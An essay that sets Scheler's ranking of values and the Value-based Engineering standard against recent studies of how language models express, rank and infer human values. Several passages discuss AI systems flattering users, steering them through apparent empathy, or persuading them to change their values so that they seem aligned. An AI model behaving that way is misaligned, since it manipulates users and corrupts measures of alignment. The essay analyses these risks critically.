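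None of the seven criteria in the finished standard mentions the height of a value. A trace of Scheler's ranking of values survives in the idea that core values are typically ones people want for their own sake, which would make efficiency an unlikely core value. But this does not help a team rank respect against privacy. For that, the team has to rely on agreement, the organisation's commitments and the law, as well as the second and third criteria, which Spiekermann traces to Kant, whom Scheler had hoped to replace.

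There is a good case for keeping the order. A retailer that profits from knowing where its customers go has a reason to rank helpfulness above privacy, and customers who enjoy the green button may agree. The criterion about the business mission gives commercial interests more influence on the ranking. European law protects privacy in the store, but in a country with weak data protection the same discussion might end with privacy ranked second. If privacy really is the higher value, a critic could object to that ranking whatever the customers, executives and legislators had decided.

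Scheler's order of values gives no clear answer in the store. Privacy seems higher if it is part of respect for persons. Helpfulness seems lower if it means saving ten minutes, but a shop assistant's kindness to a confused customer is more than a convenience. Somebody has to decide what kind of helpfulness the app offers before the order can be applied, and the customers are better placed to do this than a philosopher.

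Scheler's order would not have settled the telemedicine case either. Spiekermann and Winkler advised the start-up to put knowledge first and build a platform where doctors help one another with difficult diagnoses. Its chief executive preferred equality, so that patients without money or insurance could reach good specialists. Knowledge and equality both seem to belong to the kind of value Scheler called spiritual, so his order does not rank one above the other, which is the crudeness Hartmann complained of.

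The chief executive's choice did not turn out well. He spent another year talking to doctors' associations, which eventually declined to cooperate, and he gave up the idea of ranking doctors. The procedure had revealed the risk of distrust among doctors, but he did not want to hear about it. The outcome shows the value of listening to the people a system depends on, though it doesn't prove that knowledge was the better value to pursue. Under Value-based Engineering, executives are supposed to sign their names to the priorities they choose, so everyone knows who is responsible.

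I think the standard's way of ranking values is better for most design decisions, mainly because other people can check it. The legal check also partly fills the role Hartmann gave to the strength of values, since it protects a minimum of privacy before the team pursues anything else. Scheler's order would be more useful for challenging the result. A team that ranked convenience above respect for persons would then have to explain why, even if everyone present had agreed.

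Spiekermann and her co-workers used Scheler's account of what values are without letting his order of values decide priorities, so Han and colleagues, like anyone who relies on the order, should say which design decisions it would change. The store is also a difficult case for the idea that designers can define a finite set of values for a stable task. A set for helping people shop would surely have included privacy but could easily have missed helpfulness. Han and colleagues might reply that designers should adapt the set by talking to users. That is reasonable, but designers would then depend on those conversations for much of what the set was meant to provide.

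### Applying the standard to AI

The method has had some use outside the classroom. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, told Spiekermann that it would change 80 to 85 per cent of how one designs a system, and that he would use it again. IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice* describes an education technology project by the Austrian consultancy msg Plaut. These reports show that companies can follow the procedure, but they are weaker evidence that it leads to better products, because they come from people who chose to use the method and from the organisation that publishes the standard.

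Supporters of Value-based Engineering now also recommend it for complying with the EU AI Act, which sets strict requirements for high-risk AI systems. According to BABL AI's *Researchers Present Value-Based Engineering Solution to EU AI Act Compliance Challenges* (November 2025), the Act leaves open how developers should handle fundamental rights, risk management and transparency, particularly for general-purpose AI. A paper at that year's Digital Humanism Conference in Vienna proposed Value-based Engineering as a way to fill this gap.

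This method starts from a particular context of use, so general-purpose AI is as hard a case for it as for the idea of stable life tasks. In 2020 Spiekermann and Winkler discussed a similar problem with computer vision, which can help to recognise cancer or to guide military drones. They recommended starting the analysis as early as possible, and at the latest when someone trains or applies the system for a known industry. For a language model, much of the work would then fall to the organisation that deploys it, such as a hospital or shop.

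That organisation may not be able to do the work. The standard calls for partners who will open their systems to inspection, and Spiekermann and Winkler admit that many will not. Suppose the retailer replaces the green button with a chatbot that runs on another company's language model. The retailer can decide what the chatbot is for and how long to keep customers' questions, but it may be unable to find out what the other company does with them. Spiekermann and Winkler suggest finding a more open partner or building the component oneself, but few shops could build a language model.

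The team is also supposed to watch what happens after release and return to the register when unexpected values appear. If customers stop asking the shop assistants anything because the chatbot is quicker, the team may have to reconsider what it meant by helpfulness. This part of the procedure fits the theory of technological mediation well.

Spiekermann accepts that nobody can measure ethical success precisely. She and Winkler propose judging engineers partly by the effort they record in the register. But a retailer could keep an excellent register while its customers wait twenty minutes for help. The numerical thresholds that the standard allows in its requirements are a better test, because someone can time customers' waits and check who has looked at their location data.

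## Evidence on whether values are finite, ranked and changed by AI

Han and colleagues' proposal depends on three claims: designers can list the values a system needs for its task, values are ranked, and technology affects how people see and hold them. Researchers have since gathered data that bear on each claim, though most did not set out to test Scheler's ideas. Their results show which values people and models express, but can't show that one value really is higher than another.

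### Counting the values in a chatbot's answers

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked for values in real conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot. They took a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended more on interpretation than on fact. They then used a Claude model to describe the values in each conversation in short phrases. For Claude, they counted any normative consideration that seemed to shape the answer, stated or not, but for users they counted only values stated outright.

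Huang and colleagues identified 3,307 values for Claude and 2,483 for its users, from "filial piety" to "architectural clarity". These long lists are compatible with a small number of kinds of value, though they seem to count against the idea of a finite set. For example, "patient autonomy", "team autonomy" and "learner autonomy" are separate entries, but a follower of Scheler could call them one value in three settings. They grouped Claude's values into 266 clusters, then 26, then five: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal. Huang and colleagues also found a counterpart for each of the basic values in Schwartz's much shorter list.

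The five groups do not support Scheler either. The researchers used k-means clustering, which sorts phrases by similarity of meaning into as many groups as the user asks for. The method therefore did not discover that there are five groups, and it does not show how values rank. The personal group contains pleasure, artistic expression and spiritual fulfilment, which Scheler would have put at the bottom, near the top and at the top of his order.

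A word like "authenticity" in a request is also weak evidence of a value feeling in Scheler's sense. Authenticity was the most common value label among users, and it came up most often when they wanted help with marketing, fiction or career materials. Someone who wants an advertisement to sound authentic may care mainly about sales.

Any sample of conversations will produce a finite list of values, so its length can't show whether values are finite. A better test would be whether new values stop appearing as the sample grows. The published list is also incomplete, because the researchers protected users' privacy by dropping any value that appeared in only one or a few conversations.

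### One system, almost any task

Huang and colleagues also found that Claude's values varied with the task, which is more encouraging for Han and colleagues. Requests for relationship advice brought out "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect", while questions about controversial events brought out "historical accuracy". To measure this, Huang and colleagues compared how often a value appeared in a task with how often it would appear if values and tasks were unrelated. On their scale, anything above 4.33 is statistically significant, and the link between historical accuracy and controversial events scored 24.55. The designer of a service that only gave relationship advice could therefore reasonably start from a short list of values.

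Claude has no fixed job, and its task can change within one conversation, from what to cook to a failing marriage. A list of values for each task would also include many that rarely come up. Three-quarters of Claude's values each appeared less than 0.04 per cent of the time, but a rare value may still be the one that matters in a particular conversation.

One could instead build the finite set from the values that vary least between tasks, which were transparency, helpfulness and thoroughness. These suit the proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues to align an assistant with the standards of its role. But helpfulness and thoroughness, like utility on Hartmann's account, matter only as much as the aims they serve. A thorough guide to breaking into a neighbour's email, for example, is worse than a careless one. A general-purpose system therefore needs a way to judge its users' aims, which a short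 list of role values doesn't provide.

### How language models order values

Whether values have an order is harder to test, but researchers can at least find out what order a model gives them. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) used the Q-sort, a method from psychology in which people arrange statements in columns of fixed size. They wrote 140 moral statements and used nine columns, from −4 to +4. The top column held only eight statements, so respondents could not rate every statement as highly important.

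Thirty-five people living in 22 countries sorted the statements. Their answers fell into three broad viewpoints, which the researchers named Empathic Protection, Civic Decency, and Liberty and Accountability. Twelve language models then each ranked the same statements 20 times, ten times at each of two randomness settings.

To compare the results, Zheng and colleagues turned each statement into a point in three-dimensional space, once for the people and once for each model. They rotated one cloud of points to fit the other as closely as possible and correlated the coordinates. A score of 1 means the same arrangement, and a score near 0 means little in common. These are some of the results at the lower randomness setting:

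| Model | Agreement between its own repeated sorts | Similarity to the human arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.473 | 0.372 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.599 | 0.371 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.997 | 0.065 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.000 | undefined |

Gemini-2.5-Pro produced almost the same order every time, yet its order hardly resembled the human one. Zheng and colleagues conclude that stability and alignment are separate properties. They are surely right, but the similarity score is weak evidence for this because they built each model's cloud of points from the differences between its own ten sorts. Qwen3-32B never varied, so it had no differences to build a cloud from, and when a model barely varies, the differences are mostly noise.

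The researchers also made a simpler and more convincing comparison, correlating each model's average ranking of the statements with the human viewpoint it matched best. The median correlation was 0.143 and the highest was 0.332, so the models ranked the statements quite differently from these people.

It is not clear that every model has its own ranking of values. When the researchers reworded the instructions for GPT-5.1, its average ranking under one wording correlated with its average ranking under another at only 0.099 at one randomness setting and 0.302 at the other. They ran each wording only three times, so the exact figures may not hold up. Still, a person who ranked honesty and loyalty differently depending on how the question was phrased would not seem to have a firm ranking of the two.

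A later model that ranked values in the same order under every wording would be predictable, but it might always put wealth above life. Agreement with the 35 people would not make its order right either, because they disagreed among themselves and Scheler thought that anyone's way of preferring may depart from the true order. Zheng and colleagues say that they do not define a correct morality.

A single sort also mixes a value's strength with its height, which Hartmann kept apart. One person may put a ban on killing in the top column because killing is so grave (strength), and another may put compassion there because it is so admirable (height), but the sort records both as priority.

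### A benchmark that borrows from Scheler

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *VALCON*, name Scheler as one of their sources, along with the psychologists Schwartz, Abraham Maslow and Milton Rokeach. They describe his four levels, from the sensory to the sacred, and then arrange 158 principles of their own under survival, social order, and "civility and progress". Scheler's sensory and vital values fall under survival. Among his spiritual values, law and morality fall under social order, and truth and beauty fall under progress. The sacred, which he ranked highest, has no counterpart in their arrangement.

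The omission of the holy from the list may matter in practice. Wu and colleagues asked four models to answer ten questions from the World Values Survey as a citizen of China, the United States or Portugal would, then asked again with relevant principles added to the prompt. In both Chinese and English, and for all three countries, the models' average answers moved away from traditional authority and towards secular and self-expressive values. They accept that this does not show that the principles are universal. A believer might add that a list without the holy was likely to cause this shift.

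Their main test measures consistency, not ranking. A model receives one principle and writes short cases that comply with it or violate it. The researchers then clear the conversation and ask the same model to label each case. Consistency is the share of labels that match what the model was supposed to write. GPT-5.1 reached 99.8 per cent with Chinese prompts, while Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct reached 71.04 per cent.

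In one case, a model had to write an answer that violated a principle of physical safety. It described someone who grabs a chair from an angry roommate and ends up in a fight. When the same model labelled the case, it classed the answer as self-defence that complied with the principle. This appears to be a reversal of judgement about a value. Reviewers examined 200 mismatches between request and label and found that only 30 were such reversals. They traced 164 to the writing stage, where the model had failed to produce the kind of case it was asked for.

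High scores can also mislead when violations are rare. Qwen3-14B matched its own labels 93.49 per cent of the time, but only 9.23 per cent of its cases were violations. When the researchers gave violations and compliant cases equal weight, its score fell to 67.55 per cent.

This kind of consistency is useful, especially when the same model both acts and checks the action. But each case involves a single principle, and Wu and colleagues leave conflicts between principles to later work. Scheler's order of values was meant to resolve such conflicts. A model could apply the principles of safety and freedom correctly and still have no way to determine which should give way when a frail man wants to live alone.

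### Google Glass and the meaning of privacy

The remaining claim is that technology affects values themselves. Kudina and Verbeek examined online discussions of Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a small display and a camera, to see how people gave new meanings to privacy. The glasses may give people much less warning that they are being filmed than a raised phone usually does. People who had thought of privacy as control over their personal information now had to consider whether a stranger looking at them might be recording.

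Kudina later called this kind of process value dynamism. A technology may bring out a meaning that a value already had, shift the emphasis between meanings, or make a new one possible. Glass office doors, for example, lead people to expect openness at work and make privacy count for less. She connects this with a dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new and easy to change, we can't foresee its effects, and by the time we know them, the technology is hard to change. Kudina adds that the standards we use to judge the effects may have changed as well.

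A follower of Scheler would reply that only the situation had changed, not the value. Online discussions can't show whether the value itself changed, because people would write much the same comments in either case. Designers would still have had to revise any definition of privacy they had settled on before glasses had cameras.

### When an AI tells people what they value

A conversational AI can affect values more directly, by telling people what theirs are. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat with an AI companion named Day over several weeks. Day's instructions were to be a curious friend and did not mention values. Participants also answered Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire on a six-point scale. An AI model then answered the same questionnaire for each person, using only their chats. In a long interview, participants compared the model's answers and reasons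 with their own.

The AI's answers came within one point of the participants' own 63.6 per cent of the time, but two people picking numbers at random would come that close 44 per cent of the time. Even so, when participants saw two unlabelled charts of their values, five of the 20 preferred the AI's chart to the one based on their own answers. At the end of the study, 13 agreed that AI can understand human values, and seven thought it can have them. Some of the 13 may have believed this before the study.

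Some participants revised their view of themselves. One man had rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6. The AI, answering for him, gave it 2 because the subject had never come up in the chats. After reading this explanation, he decided that the AI was right and that he just didn't think about it. A woman had also given herself 5 for caring about nature. When she saw the AI's 2, she accepted that she cared a lot but did little about it. Another participant was less easily persuaded. The AI had concluded that wealth mattered little to him, partly because he once mentioned a cheap but good kebab.

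In *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026) interpret these episodes through Ihde and Verbeek. On their reading, an AI can present a person's values to them without having any, just as a thermometer shows the temperature without feeling warm. They also see automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, which some participants noticed in themselves as it happened.

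The interviews are good evidence that an AI can change what people believe about their own values. They are weaker evidence that it changes the values people hold, and they provide no evidence that it changes what a value such as security is. The participants were mostly in their early twenties, and the researchers recruited them through their own networks. We also don't know whether someone who revised a view during an interview would still hold the new view a month later.

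However, participants did not accept every portrait of themselves. The researchers also had an AI answer personal questions in each participant's voice and, separately, in the voice of someone with opposite values. Without knowing which was which, participants rated how much the answers were "like me" on a scale from 1 to 6. The imitation averaged 4.83 and the opposite 2.27. But an opposite is easy to spot, so a more revealing test would show people a chart with two or three plausible errors and count how many they persuaded themselves were correct.

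### A target that moves

Changes like these create a problem for measuring alignment by agreement. In the national security example, the man's score was 5 and the AI's was 2. The AI could close this gap by learning more about him and raising its score to 5. But if he lowered his own score to 2 instead, the AI would appear perfectly aligned without having learned anything. Developers who train a system to reduce the gap therefore reward it for persuading users to change their values as much as for learning what those values are.

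The same uncertainty affects the conversations with Claude. In about a fifth of the supportive exchanges in which a user expressed a value, Claude's responses expressed it too. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this is proper responsiveness or flattery, and their method does not record who raised the value first.

Such change can be useful. One participant found that she had misread several questions and that the AI had read them correctly, so her revised answers described her better. The woman who cared about nature learned something she might want to act on. The problem in the man's case was the reason for the change. The AI treated his silence as indifference, although people seldom tell a friend that they want their country to be stable.

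Yun and colleagues worry most about what they call "weaponized empathy", where a system uses its apparent understanding of people to steer them. They suggest adding some friction. A system could ask for the user's own answer first, then show the evidence behind its answer and give reasons for and against it. This would help with honest mistakes, but less with a company that profits from changing people's values, since that company would also choose which evidence to show.

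### Thick models of value as a rival

We can't tell whether a person's values have improved or merely shifted without some account of what values are, and alignment researchers seldom give one. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues reviewed 94 papers on value alignment for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values and 82 per cent used preferences in their place. They also judged that 53 per cent treated values as static and only 3 per cent described them "thickly", as part of the social life in which people hold them.

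The figures on definitions and preferences are more reliable than the others. Pairs of reviewers agreed about 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defined values and 85 per cent on preferences, but only about half the time on whether it treated values as static or described them thickly. The sample also leans towards preferences, because every paper cited at least one of four well-known works, most of which are about training AI on human feedback.

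Scheler's order of values would fill the gap that Smart and colleagues point out, but probably not in a way that would satisfy them. They want researchers to treat values as things that people construct in particular cultures and that change over time, whereas Scheler's order is the same everywhere and never changes.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) offer a rival account that allows values to change. They object that a preference ordering records what someone chooses but not why, so it can't distinguish a value from an addiction or a passing fashion. Written principles such as "be helpful" don't specify what helpfulness means when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. Edelman and colleagues instead propose "thick models of value", which restrict the form a value can take but not its content, as grammar does for sentences.

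One such restriction is that a value must be part of living well and not just a means to something else. The researchers describe a project by Klingefjord and colleagues, who asked people how a chatbot should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. An AI interviewer asked participants what they would pay attention to in choosing a good response, such as whether it was kind or supportive. In a poll of preferences, they would have disagreed over what to recommend, and in an open text box they might have written slogans.

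Edelman and colleagues' approach has much in common with Scheler's, which also separates values from choices. Unlike Scheler, however, they do not rank values in a fixed order. They ask whether one value improves on another from the point of view of the person who holds it, for instance by correcting an error or an omission. When honesty and tact conflict, a person may find a broader value, such as respect for the listener, that explains when each should come first.

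This gives sensible results for the interviews. The woman's new view of herself corrected an omission, because she had overlooked the difference between caring and acting. The man's new view made no such correction, because a topic's absence from a few weeks of chat doesn't show that his original answer was wrong. In the earlier home assistant example, a thick model could also record why the woman with diabetes wants to limit sweets, which would help the assistant treat her granddaughter's birthday as an exception.

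Thick models are still mostly theoretical, as Edelman and colleagues acknowledge, and they are also vulnerable to persuasion. The man endorsed his new answer immediately. Edelman and colleagues would ask whether he still endorsed it after further reflection, but a persuasive system could take part in that reflection too and supply better reasons than his silence. If it persuaded a whole community through a series of steps that each looked reasonable, its members might approve of every change and still lose sight of something valuable. Scheler could call that a loss even if nobody still felt it, but he could not have told them how to check for it.
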